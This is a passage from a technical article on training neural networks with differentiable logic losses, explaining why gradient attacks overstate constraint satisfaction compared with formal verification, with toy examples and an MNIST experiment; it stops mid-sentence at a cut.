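# Attack-tested versus formally verified constraint satisfaction in networks trained with logic losses

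## Logic losses, attacks and verifiers: what is being compared

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. For some uses, the network must also obey a rule. For example, an image classifier should not change its answer when a little noise shifts the pixels. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network, the oldest benchmark in the field. ACAS Xu takes five measurements of two aircraft and picks one of five manoeuvres, and it should not pick one that is unsafe in the situation.

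Networks seldom learn such rules from examples alone. To help, an engineer can write the rule as a logical formula, turn it into a penalty and add that to the training objective. After training, the engineer can check the network by searching for inputs that break the rule, or by using a program to try to prove mathematically that no such input exists. On the same network, the search often finds almost no violations, while the program proves the rule for only a small share of cases.

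The rules in question are specifications of this form:

for every x′ in B(x, ε), φ(x, x′, y) holds.

Here x is a data point, y is its correct label, and B(x, ε) is the set of all inputs that differ from x by at most ε in every coordinate. For an image, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. The formula φ is the condition the outputs must satisfy. A standard example is classification robustness, which requires that f(x′)_y ≥ f(x′)ᵢ for every class i, where f(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i. This means that no permitted change to the image may raise another class's score above the correct class's score.

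### From a formula to a loss

Gradient descent needs a number that falls gradually as the network improves, but a logical formula is only true or false. A differentiable logic supplies that number. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, describe it as a language for writing properties and an interpretation function that turns each expression into a loss.

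*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system built for this purpose, also called DL2, which assigns 0 to a satisfied formula and a positive penalty to a violated one. Fuzzy logics are older and use degrees of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so the loss is one minus the truth value. Gödel logic is the simplest fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logics usually have no rule for comparing two numbers, so the table uses the one adopted in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024).

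| Expression | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | 1 − max(a − b, 0) / (abs(a) + abs(b)) |
| φ and ψ | sum of the two values | minimum of the two values |
| φ or ψ | product of the two values | maximum of the two values |
| Loss | the value itself | 1 minus the value |

Suppose that the network looks at a handwritten 7 and gives a score of 2 to "7", 3 to "1" and 6 to "9". Robustness requires the score for "7" to be at least as large as both others. DL2 yields max(3 − 2, 0) + max(6 − 2, 0) = 5. Under the Gödel logic the two comparisons have truth values 0.8 and 0.5, the minimum is 0.5, and so the loss is 0.5. Now let the score for "1" drop from 3 to 2.5. The DL2 loss falls to 4.5, but the Gödel loss stays where it was, because a minimum depends only on the worse of the two comparisons. The property that the Gödel "and" lacks goes by the name of shadow-lifting: an improvement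 in either part should improve the whole. (QLL, a logic from 2026, gets it back by replacing minimum and maximum with smooth approximations.)

For the same formula and network output, the choice of logic can reverse the direction of the training update. Suppose a rule for traffic signs requires the total probability p that the network gives to danger signs to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. At p = 0.3, the DL2 loss is 0.28 × 0.68 ≈ 0.19, and it decreases as p decreases. The Gödel truth values are about 0.13 for "at most 0.02" and 0.47 for "at least 0.98", because the comparison rule used here measures a violation relative to the size of the numbers compared. Gödel logic takes the maximum for "or", which is 0.47, so the loss decreases as p increases.

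Fischer and colleagues prove that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula φ holds at the given values of x and x′. The translation leaves out the quantifier "for every x′", so a zero loss at one x′ does not show that φ holds in the rest of the region. DL2 uses a search procedure in place of the quantifier. Ślusarz and colleagues criticise DL2 for treating the quantifier outside the language, and their own system makes it part of the syntax.

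### The training loop

Ideally, training would minimise the largest logic loss anywhere in the region. Nobody can compute that maximum cheaply, so the loop uses the worst input that a short search turns up:

1. Draw a batch of labelled inputs (x, y).
2. For each x, search B(x, ε) for an input x\* with a high logic loss. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts inside the region, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from x back to the limit. Then it repeats.
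3. Compute the total loss, λ_P · L_pred(x, y) + λ_C · L_logic(x, x\*, y). The prediction loss L_pred penalises wrong labels on the original data, and the logic loss penalises the violation at x\*.
4. Change the weights by one gradient step that lowers the total, then go back to step 1.

The search in step 2 changes the input and leaves the weights alone, and step 4 does the reverse.

The region limit is in the projection rather than the loss because, as Fischer and colleagues note, a loss that also contained the condition "x′ is within ε of x" would add together two terms of very different size. A gradient method would then work on one and neglect the other. Clipping each coordinate enforces the limit exactly and takes almost no computation.

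They also run the search on the negated formula, looking for the x′ that minimises the loss of "not φ". Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan instead maximise the loss of φ itself. The two searches can behave differently. If the rule is "score at least 3" and the current score is 5, the DL2 loss of the rule is max(3 − 5, 0) = 0. It stays at 0 for small changes to the input, so its gradient gives the search no direction. The negated rule, "score below 3", has a loss of 2 at the same input, and its gradient leads towards a violation. The attack loss, meaning the function that the search optimises, therefore affects what the search can find even when the formula stays the same.

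Searching is slow as well. With 50 PGD steps per batch, robustness training on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) took Fischer and colleagues 866 seconds per pass through the data, against 14 seconds without the logic loss. They used 7 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Plain PGD also depends heavily on a manually chosen step size. Flinkow and colleagues switched to AutoPGD, which adapts its step size automatically. They ran it with 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 random restarts, and doubled the number of steps for testing.

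The weights λ_P and λ_C settle how much prediction accuracy the training gives up for the rule. Fischer and colleagues fixed them by hand, with a weight of 0.2 on the logic loss for robustness on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. A fixed weight makes comparisons between logics unfair, because a DL2 loss of 5 and a Gödel loss of 0.5 can describe the same violation. The 2024 comparison therefore used GradNorm, a method that treats the weights as trainable and adjusts them so that both losses make progress at similar rates. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use a direct formula:

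λ = 0.5 × (size of the gradient of the prediction loss) / (size of the gradient of the logic loss).

Balancing does not rule out degenerate solutions, so a pass rate on a specification means little without the prediction accuracy. In the 2024 comparison, one CIFAR-10 rule required, roughly, that if the network gives "cat" a high probability, it must rank "dog" above "frog". A network trained with the Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy logic, resisted the attack on 97.07% of test images but labelled only 18.66% of them correctly, compared with 62.83% for ordinary training. It had learned to keep the probability of the "if" class low, which makes the implication true regardless of the ranking.

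### Random samples, attacks and proofs

The three measures in common use come from *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021). The measures are based on three questions: does the constraint hold, how easily can an attacker find a violation, and how often would an average user encounter one? Let X be a set of N data points, and let 1[…] be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

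- **Random pass rate** (constraint accuracy, CAcc): draw n inputs uniformly from each region and take the share that satisfies φ. CAcc = (1/N) Σₓ (1/n) Σ 1[φ holds at x′], where the inner sum runs over the n random inputs x′.
- **Attack pass rate** (constraint security, CSec): run an attack A on each region and test the input A(x) that it returns. CSec = (1/N) Σₓ 1[φ holds at A(x)].
- **Verified rate** (constraint satisfaction, CSat): CSat = (1/N) Σₓ 1[φ holds at every x′ in B(x, ε)].

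The DL2 paper uses "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues renamed constraint security, so its figures of 99% and above are results against an attack. The last formula defines the true share of points where the specification holds, but experiments report the share that a verifier proved, which can be smaller. From here on, "true rate" means the share in the formula and "verified rate" means the reported share.

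A proof covers every input in the region, including whichever one an attack would have returned. If the verifier is correct, a verified point therefore passes every possible attack at the same radius. An attack that fails has only examined the inputs along its own path. This gives a fixed order for one network, one radius and one set of points:

verified rate ≤ true rate ≤ attack pass rate.

By the same argument, the true rate is also at most the random pass rate. Casadio and colleagues point out that the random pass rate is not guaranteed to be higher or lower than the pass rate under attack. On the CIFAR-10 rule above, with the Gödel logic, 65.08% of random inputs satisfied the formula while the attack failed on 86.08% of images, so random sampling found violations more often than the gradient search did. A likely reason is that the Gödel implication has a zero gradient over much of its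 range, which gives PGD no direction to follow.

Random sampling is usually by far the weakest test, though, because the inputs have so many dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. In a linear network where increasing any one pixel by ε raises or lowers the score by ε, an attack can move every pixel by ε in the harmful direction and shift the score by 784ε. In a uniform random sample, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about √(784/3) · ε ≈ 16ε. The chance of a random sample having even a fifth of the attack's effect is below one in a million. Real networks are not linear, but measurements on them show the same pattern. For an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.4, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan found that 79.41% of random inputs kept the output probabilities within 0.1 of their original values, while only 0.02% of images survived the attack. Casadio and colleagues got random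 pass rates of 100% and over 98% on two robustness properties and saw no point in discussing them further.

Their verified rates were more informative. On Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) at ε = 0.1, the verifier proved that the outputs move by at most 10 for 0.5% of test images after ordinary training and 65.8% after training with a logic loss for that property. Training on a stricter property, which limits the output change to 10 times the input change, raised the share to 100%. At this radius the stricter property allows a movement of at most 1, a tenth of what the proof allowed. The verifier could not prove the stricter property itself for any image. These figures can't be used to measure the gap between attack and proof results, because the attacked networks had 100 hidden neurons and the verified ones only 30.

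### What a verifier returns

The reduction to 30 neurons was meant to make verification practical. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix whether each neuron's input is positive, the whole network becomes a linear function, and a linear specification is easy to check over the region. But 30 neurons allow 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and 100 neurons allow about 10³⁰. A complete verifier accounts for all of them without checking each one separately, by splitting the problem into cases and using bounds on the outputs to discard many combinations at once. Given enough time, it either proves the specification or finds an input that violates it. Because the problem is NP-complete, verifying large networks remains infeasible in the worst case.

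Marabou, the complete verifier in the logic-loss experiments of Casadio, Flinkow and their colleagues, combines logical case-splitting with integer programming and bound computations. Like most such tools, it searches for a counterexample, so "SAT" means that it has found a violation and the specification is refuted at that point. "UNSAT" means that no violating input exists, which proves the specification.

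An incomplete verifier skips the case-splitting and computes only an outer estimate of the possible outputs. Take two neurons that both equal the input x′, with x′ between 0 and 1, and let the network output their difference. The output is always 0. A tool that bounds each neuron separately uses only the fact that both lie between 0 and 1, so its bounds on the difference are −1 and 1. The specification "output at most 0.5" is true, but the tool cannot prove it. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that such a tool may also propose a spurious counterexample, with an output that the loose estimate allows but the network does not produce. *E-Globe* (2026) also classifies gradient attacks as incomplete verification. This is unusual but makes sense, because an attack can only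 refute a specification, just as an outer bound can only prove one.

A complete verifier with a time limit can also leave queries undecided. Both studies by Flinkow and colleagues gave Marabou 30 seconds per query. Which queries it solves in that time depends on the software as much as on the network. In the benchmarks of *Marabou 2.0* (2024), one query took the older version 744.2 seconds and the new one 17.1. Under a 30-second limit, the update would have changed the result for the same network and data point from "unknown" to "proved". Marabou is also not the fastest option. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs its bound computations on graphics processors. Marabou was not among the entrants. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou for the 2026 study because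 it accepts a wider class of specifications than some rivals.

A refutation is easier for someone else to check than a proof, because they can run the network on the violating input. Rounding complicates this check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another earned credit for refuting a slightly relaxed version of it. Under the 2026 rules, Ladner and colleagues require the input to lie exactly inside the region, and a counterexample whose output qualifies only within a tolerance of 0.0001 cannot overturn another tool's proof. There is no such quick test for a proof, and a bug in the verifier could produce a false one. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) mentions a partial remedy for Marabou, a certified checker that goes through the proof record after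 each run. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds.

### Two parts of the gap

The gap is the attack pass rate minus the verified rate. Each data point in the gap passed the attack but was not proved to satisfy the specification. Either the verifier refuted the specification there, which means the attack missed a real violation, or the verifier was inconclusive, and the specification may well hold.

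Consider an invented test of 100 points:

| | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack found no violation | 40 | 28 | 22 | 90 |
| Attack found a violation | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

The attack pass rate is 90% and the verified rate is 40%. The gap of 50 percentage points consists of 28 from missed violations and 22 from unknowns. The true rate is at least 40%, because those points have proofs, and at most 65%, because the verifier refuted 35%. The attack lowers the upper bound to 62%, because it found violations at three of the points on which the verifier ran out of time. The attack pass rate therefore overstates the true rate by 28 to 50 percentage points, and only a longer verifier run could narrow that range.

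Published results rarely include the inner cells of such a table, but the totals still limit how many violations the attack could have found. The attack broke 10 points, so it found at most 10 of the 35 refuted points and missed at least 25. If a paper reports 2 refutations and 58 unknowns instead of 35 and 25, with the same rates otherwise, the gap is still 50 points, but the verifier left nearly all of them undecided. Two networks can therefore show the same gap for different reasons, and the gap can't be attributed to the attack without knowing the unknown count.

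Some papers drop the unknowns from the denominator. In the invented test that gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Flinkow and colleagues report their 2024 results this way, but they print the counts beside the percentages, so a reader can add the unknowns back. They also ran the verifier on only 500 randomly chosen images from the test set of 10,000, while the attack figures cover the full set. Chance alone can therefore move a verified rate by about four percentage points in either direction, which matters for a small gap but hardly affects one of 50 points.

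## Why a low loss at tested points leaves the worst case open

A logic loss is a number for one input, while a specification covers every input in a region. Fix the network's weights and a data point x, and write ℓ(x′) for the logic loss at x′. Let T be the finite set of inputs in B(x, ε) that an attack or a random sampler has tried. Every member of T lies in the region, so

max of ℓ over T ≤ max of ℓ over B(x, ε).

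With DL2, the specification holds throughout the region exactly when the maximum loss over the region is 0. Nobody has computed that maximum, so training reduces the loss at tested points instead. That loss can fall to 0 while the maximum stays the same or even rises. The tested points give a lower bound on the maximum, but a proof needs an upper bound.

Training with PGD minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Flinkow and colleagues say so in the remarks on future work in their 2024 comparison, but in the verification part they call the same quantity an upper bound. In both places they cite Urban and Miné's 2021 survey, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, which agrees with "lower bound". The error matters because if training drove an upper bound to 0, that would prove the specification at the training points.

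The derivation of DL2's training loop shows where the inequality enters. Fischer and colleagues start from the goal of choosing the weights that maximise the probability, for a random data point x, that φ holds for every z. This is the same as minimising the probability that some z violates φ. They then assume that, for each x and each setting of the weights, they have an optimal z\*, an input that violates φ whenever any input does. Under that assumption, "φ holds for every z" and "φ holds at z\*" are equivalent, so they can drop the quantifier without losing rigour.

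The algorithm then replaces z\* with an approximation found by PGD, the "satisfied or violated" test with the DL2 loss, and the distribution of data with the training set. The theorem that a zero loss means satisfaction supports only the use of the loss, because it concerns one given input. Replacing z\* with PGD's approximation turns the equivalence into an inequality. A perfect search would restore the equivalence, but only for the data points it examined and the weights at that moment.

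### A network with a narrow dip

A network with one input and three hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. The specification is f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1], and the network is

f(x) = 1 − k · (ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.6)).

The bracketed term is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises linearly to 0.05 at x = 0.55, falls linearly back to 0 at x = 0.6 and stays there. So f equals 1 except for a V-shaped dip between x = 0.5 and x = 0.6, and k sets the depth of the dip.

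When k = 40, the minimum of f is 1 − 40 × 0.05 = −1, at x = 0.55, and the specification fails on the interval (0.525, 0.575). If we test the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, f is 1 at all of them, so the DL2 loss, max(−f(x), 0), is 0 at every tested point even though its maximum over the region is 1.

Random points can also miss the violations. The violations fill 5% of the region, so the probability that 20 random points all miss them is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If all 20 pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence that violations fill less than 14% of the region's volume, but the specification allows none.

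Outside (0.5, 0.6), f is flat, so PGD has no gradient to follow and doesn't move, whatever the step size. Even an attack that starts at the centre of the region, x = 0.5, stays there, because most software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. The nearest violations are just over 0.025 from that point.

The attack loss decides how much of the dip is useful to the search. An attack that maximises the DL2 loss of the specification moves only if it starts on a violation, since that loss is flat everywhere else. Twenty random starts then fail as often as 20 random points, about 36% of the time. If the attack minimises f itself, any start between 0.5 and 0.6 leads down into the dip, provided the steps are too small to jump over it. The probability that 20 starts all fail drops to 0.9²⁰, about 12%. (Clipped losses weaken attacks on trained networks too.)

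DL2 was partly a response to flat gradients at points where a rule fails. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires two numbers to equal 1. The rule fails at (0.2, 0.2), but the loss from an older system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, has a zero gradient there, so training cannot continue. DL2's loss has a slope of −1 in both coordinates at that point. This slope helps training but not an attack, which needs a slope where the rule still holds.

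Now change k to 10. The minimum of f rises to 0.5 and the specification holds. Two cheap checks give the same verdict on both networks:

| | k = 40 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum of f on [0, 1] | −1 (violated) | 0.5 (satisfied) |
| Smallest value at the eleven grid points | 1 | 1 |
| Range from interval arithmetic | −35 to 37 | −8 to 10 |

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. For x in [0, 1], the three ReLU terms lie in [0, 0.5], [0, 0.45] and [0, 0.4]. The bracket therefore lies between −2 × 0.45 = −0.9 and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so with k = 10 the computed range of f is [−8, 10]. To reach −8, the first and third neurons would have to be at their maximum while the middle one is at 0, which is impossible because all three grow with x. Interval arithmetic does not account for this, so it cannot prove a specification that holds by a comfortable margin.

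Both networks would therefore pass the attack but remain unverified. At k = 40 the attack missed a real violation, and at k = 10 the verifier's bounds were too loose.

A complete verifier can tell the two apart by splitting the input interval at the kinks, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. The network is linear on each of the four pieces. With k = 10, the pieces are 1, 6 − 10x, 10x − 5 and 1. A linear function on an interval has its minimum at an endpoint, so checking the endpoints gives a minimum of 0.5, which proves the specification. With k = 40, the same check finds a violation at x = 0.55.

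This splitting works only with the exact linear formulas. On [0.6, 1], where f is constantly 1, bounding the neurons one by one still gives [−7, 9]. The alternative is to keep these crude bounds and split further. The lower bound on a cell of width w there is 1 − 20w, so eight cells of width 0.05 are enough. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the same combination in real tools, where an incomplete method supplies the bounds and branch and bound keeps splitting the problem until the bounds are tight enough to settle it.

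### The price of covering a region with points

Tested points can yield a proof if something limits how fast the network changes between them. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. It is a number L with

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′| for all x and x′ in the region.

Suppose the tested points form a grid with spacing h, and let m be the smallest value of f on the grid. Every x in the region lies within h/2 of some grid point g, so f(x) ≥ f(g) − L·h/2 ≥ m − L·h/2. This bounds the true minimum on both sides:

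m − L·h/2 ≤ min of f over the region ≤ m.

For the network with the dip, L equals k, the slope of the V. With the same eleven grid points, m = 1 and h = 0.1, the lower bound at k = 10 is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which proves the specification. At k = 40 it is 1 − 40 × 0.05 = −1, which leaves a violation possible. The eleven function values are the same for both networks, and only the Lipschitz constant differs. In both cases the bound happens to equal the true minimum, so no argument from these values and this L can give a higher one.

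To turn a margin of 1 into a proof at k = 40, the grid spacing h must satisfy 40 × h/2 ≤ 1, so h ≤ 0.05, which takes 20 cells across [0, 1]. Testing on this finer grid reveals the violation because the grid includes x = 0.55.

With d inputs, and distance measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the bound is still L·h/2, but the grid needs 20 cells in every direction, or 20ᵈ in total. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu that is 3.2 million cells, which a computer can handle. For an MNIST image with each of its 784 pixels ranging from 0 to 1, it is 20⁷⁸⁴, about 10¹⁰²⁰. At ε = 0.1 the region is only 0.2 wide, so four cells per pixel are enough, but the total is still 4⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁴⁷². The number of cells stops growing with the dimension only when a single cell covers the region, which here requires ε ≤ 1/40 = 0.025.

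*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves a version of this bound for classifiers. The margin is the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's score. The constant is the sum of the two classes' Lipschitz constants, since one score can fall while the other rises. If the grid is fine enough for the margins at its points, the nearest misclassified input is at most half a cell closer to the image than the nearest misclassified grid point. Half a cell is half the grid spacing if distance means the largest change to any pixel, but 14 times the spacing for Euclidean distance in 784 dimensions. The method also requires a Lipschitz constant, and a tight one is hard to estimate. A loose one is safe but means the grid must be finer.

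This argument does not work with DL2's loss, because the loss discards the margin. It is 0 wherever f is positive, whether f is 1 or 0.001. The covering bound on the loss is then 0 + L·h/2, which is above zero for any spacing h, so no grid is fine enough. A proof must use the signed value of f instead. In STL and QLL, as Flinkow and colleagues explain in the 2026 study, the whole range from −∞ to 0 counts as satisfaction, so these losses preserve information about the margin by which the formula holds.

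Random sampling also requires far more points as the input dimension grows. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) studies controllers with a violation measure that is clipped at zero, as in DL2. Its bound on the worst violation combines a statistical error from the sampling with a geometric error from the gaps between samples. When the two are best balanced, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)) for N samples and d inputs. Halving it therefore takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples, which is 8 times for one input, 128 times for five, and more than 10²³⁶ times for an MNIST image.

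Some tools provide a weaker guarantee instead. *ModelGuard* (2021), which checks models against observed data at run time, starts from a uniform grid and a Lipschitz constant. Its developers drop the grid because it becomes "prohibitively large", and the final version gives only a probabilistic bound on how much of the space the samples cover. That bound may be adequate against random faults, but it offers less protection against an adversary, who can target the uncovered part.

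Complete verifiers avoid the grid by working with the pieces on which the network is linear. The example has four such pieces whether k is 10 or 10,000, while the grid would have to be a thousand times finer for the larger k. The difficulty for these verifiers comes from the number of neurons instead.

### Retraining on the violations that a search finds

If a search finds the violation at x = 0.55, training can use it, but the loss does not determine how the network changes. Halving k from 40 to 20 brings the loss at 0.55 down to 0 and raises the minimum of f to 0, so the specification holds everywhere. Shifting all three kinks to the right by 0.05 makes f(0.55) = 1, so the loss at 0.55 is also 0, but the violations move to (0.575, 0.625). At the tested point, the second network looks better than the first because its margin is 1 instead of 0.

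Repeating the search and the training may or may not finish the job. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse a strict version of this cycle:

1. A verifier looks for the input that violates the specification most.
2. If the specification holds even there, the procedure stops.
3. Otherwise the input joins a list, and the procedure chooses new weights that satisfy the specification at every input on the list while keeping performance as good as possible. Then it returns to step 1.

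They describe the full problem as having infinitely many constraints, one for each input in the region, and step 3 as a relaxed problem that keeps only finitely many of them. Any weights that solve the full problem also satisfy the relaxed constraints, but weights that satisfy the relaxed constraints may not solve the full problem, so step 1 has to run again.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. For ReLU networks with an unbounded set of inputs, they show that it can run forever. The dip gives some intuition for why bounds matter. If each round moves it 0.05 to the right, it leaves [0, 1] after ten rounds, but on an unbounded line it can keep moving forever. They also show that termination isn't guaranteed when step 1 may return any violation instead of the worst one. It remains open whether the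 procedure always terminates for the bounded regions that robustness and ACAS Xu specifications use.

In the repair experiments, the theoretical weakness of using arbitrary violations did no visible harm. Verifiers that stopped at the first violation consistently gave faster repairs on ACAS Xu networks and an MNIST network than verifiers that searched for the worst one. Using the worst violations often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding them usually took more time than the reduction saved. Attacks also sped up repair. These results support using fast searches to find violations for training, but not to decide when to stop, since the procedure still relies on a complete verifier to establish that no violations remain.

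Training with a logic loss is less strict than this procedure. It keeps no list of violations, so a violation removed by one batch can return when a later batch changes the weights. It also treats the logic loss as a penalty, which the optimiser can trade against prediction accuracy, whereas repair treats each listed violation as a constraint.

Training also has a selection effect. It lowers the loss at the inputs that PGD finds, so the violations that survive are more likely to be ones that PGD has trouble finding. A test that also uses PGD, perhaps with more steps, searches much the same places. Flinkow and colleagues similarly note of their 2024 results that the attack pass rate can be high because the network is robust or because the attack has poor settings, and readers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

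### What the adequacy theorem covers

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), who include some of QLL's developers, call a loss adequate if a low value guarantees that the model satisfies the specification and a model that satisfies it has a correspondingly low loss. They consider DL2's theorem of little use for establishing adequacy because it ties satisfaction to a loss of exactly 0, which training rarely reaches, and does not explain why reducing the loss from 5 to 4 should bring the network any closer to satisfying the formula.

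Their solution is to make satisfaction a matter of degree. They define the degree to which a network satisfies φ at an input x as e^(−loss), where the loss is the signed QLL value. A loss of 0 gives 1, a loss of 1 gives about 0.37, and a loss of −1 gives about 2.72. They also give each logical proof a numerical strength. It starts from basic facts, which are the label and the network's outputs at x, and combines their values according to the rules the proof uses. The provability of φ is the highest strength that any proof of it can reach. The theorem states that the degree of satisfaction equals provability:

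e^(−loss of φ at x) = provability of φ, given the outputs at x.

Loss and satisfaction are linked by definition, so the substantive part of the result is the link to provability. The result gives every loss value a logical meaning, and lowering the loss at x raises the degree to which the network satisfies φ at x.

There is a good argument for measuring constraint satisfaction by degree. In the example, k = 19.9 gives a minimum of 0.005 and k = 20.1 gives −0.005. Under a yes-or-no specification, the first network passes and the second fails, although they are almost the same function. Capucci and colleagues find such opposite verdicts unreasonable and want verification to become quantitative. But a quantitative verdict on a region would still depend on the minimum over that region, so it would still require a bound on that minimum.

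The theorem holds for each x in the region separately. At k = 40, it assigns a satisfaction of 2.72 to x = 0.3 and 0.37 to x = 0.55. Both values are correct, but the value at 0.3 gives no information about the value at 0.55. The theory covers quantifiers over finite sets, such as "for every class i", because these are long conjunctions. Capucci and colleagues state that the theory does not cover the quantifier over all perturbations of a 28 × 28 image. An adversarial search replaces that quantifier, as in DL2.

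Even at a single input, the loss used in training only approximates ordinary true-or-false logic. A parameter p controls how closely QLL's smooth "and" and "or" follow maximum and minimum. Flinkow and colleagues prove in the 2026 study that a formula is true exactly when its loss is at most 0, but their proof is for the limit in which p is infinite. For finite p, the smooth "and" is safe because its loss is never below that of the worse part. The smooth "or", however, can make a false formula appear satisfied. With p = 1, two false alternatives with a loss of 0.5 each combine to 0.5 − log 2 ≈ −0.19. The error for two alternatives is at most (log 2)/p, or about 0.14 at p = 5, so it is easy to control by raising p. Flinkow and colleagues nevertheless name the lack of a proven bound between the loss at test time and the true-or-false specification as a limitation of their work.

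Other proofs about differentiable logics have the same scope. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) use the proof assistant Rocq to check the properties of several logics, and correct errors in earlier work. They also give proof rules for DL2 and a restricted version of STL and show that the rules are sound. The formulas in these logics are again propositional, with "and", "or" and comparisons but no quantifier over a continuous region. These proofs make it safer to trust the translation of a formula into a loss, but they do not change what a loss at one point can establish.

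Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers that work by integration. A natural version would replace the sum inside the smooth "and" with an average over the region, giving (1/p) · log(average of e^(−p·f(x))). For the dip with k = 40, this is about −0.80 at p = 1, so the specification looks satisfied. At p = 5 it is about 0.08, correctly showing a violation, and as p grows it approaches the true worst value of 1. The result depends on a violation's volume as well as its depth, so a narrow violation can have too little effect on the average to be detected unless p is large. If the average is estimated from 20 random samples that all miss the violations, the result is negative for every p.

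### Training on bounds from above

Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The usual method, interval bound propagation, applies the example's interval arithmetic to the whole network and computes the loss from the worst outputs that the intervals allow. If that loss is low enough to imply satisfaction, the specification holds throughout the region around that training point, though new data points need their own check. The drawback is that the network must satisfy the loose bound and not just the specification. In the example, the interval lower bound is 1 − 0.9k, so training would have to reduce k to about 1.1, which leaves a dip 0.06 deep where the specification allows a depth of 1. The network then cannot fit data that require a deeper dip. This is a toy version of the accuracy loss that Urban and Miné report for certified training, as do Kaulen and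 colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues also report that interval methods currently give the best certified results despite their loose bounds. Several recent methods recover some accuracy by combining upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the interval loss and the PGD loss. This average can fall on either side of the true worst case, so a low value no longer certifies the network, which again needs a verifier.

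## MNIST digits in 2025: every attack failed, but at most a fifth of answered queries were proved

Flinkow and colleagues posted their comparison of logics in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. In the last experiment, they attacked and verified the same three networks on the same specification, which directly measures the gap between attack-tested and formally verified satisfaction. The two networks trained with a logic loss passed the attack on every test image, so any image the verifier refutes for them is one where the attack missed a violation.

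### Three networks and one specification

The networks share a small convolutional design, in which the first layers slide small grids of weights across the image instead of connecting every pixel to every neuron. Two such layers, with 4 and 8 filters, feed a layer of 16 neurons and then 10 outputs, one for each digit. Flinkow and colleagues kept the design this small so that a verifier could handle it. The baseline network learned from the labels alone. The other two also had a logic loss, from DL2 in one case and from fuzzy logic in the other, for the specification

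for every x′ in B(x, 0.4), z(x′) ≥ 3,

where z is the network's raw score, or logit, for the correct digit. MNIST pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so ε = 0.4 lets black turn to a mid-grey and white fade to 0.6.

The formula has a single comparison and no "and" or "or", so all the fuzzy logics give the same loss and one network can stand for them. The two losses are

- DL2: max(3 − z, 0)
- fuzzy logic: max(3 − z, 0) / (3 + abs(z)).

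At z = 2 they are 1 and 0.2, and both are 0 once z reaches 3. The fuzzy loss is also flat at 1 for every z of 0 or below, so it can guide training only while z is between 0 and 3.

The attack was AutoPGD. The paper gives only one range of settings for all its experiments, so the attack's exact strength here is unclear. For the proofs, Flinkow and colleagues wrote the specification in Vehicle, a language that translates a formula about a neural network into queries for a verifier, here Marabou. Vehicle can also generate a training loss from the same specification, but they used their own losses. They randomly picked 500 test images and gave Marabou 30 seconds for each image, at five radii from 0.1 to 0.4.

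The formula was a compromise. Elsewhere in the paper they prefer standard robustness, which limits how far the output probabilities at x′ may move from those at x. That formula involves two runs of the network, and Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness* warns that Marabou allows only one occurrence of a network per specification. In principle, because x is a fixed image, the engineer could compute the network's ten outputs at x beforehand and insert them as constants. Casadio and colleagues obtained proofs for a formula of this kind.

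The second obstacle was the conversion of logits into probabilities. The usual function for this is softmax, which gives class y the probability

e^(z_y) / (sum of e^(zᵢ) over all classes i).

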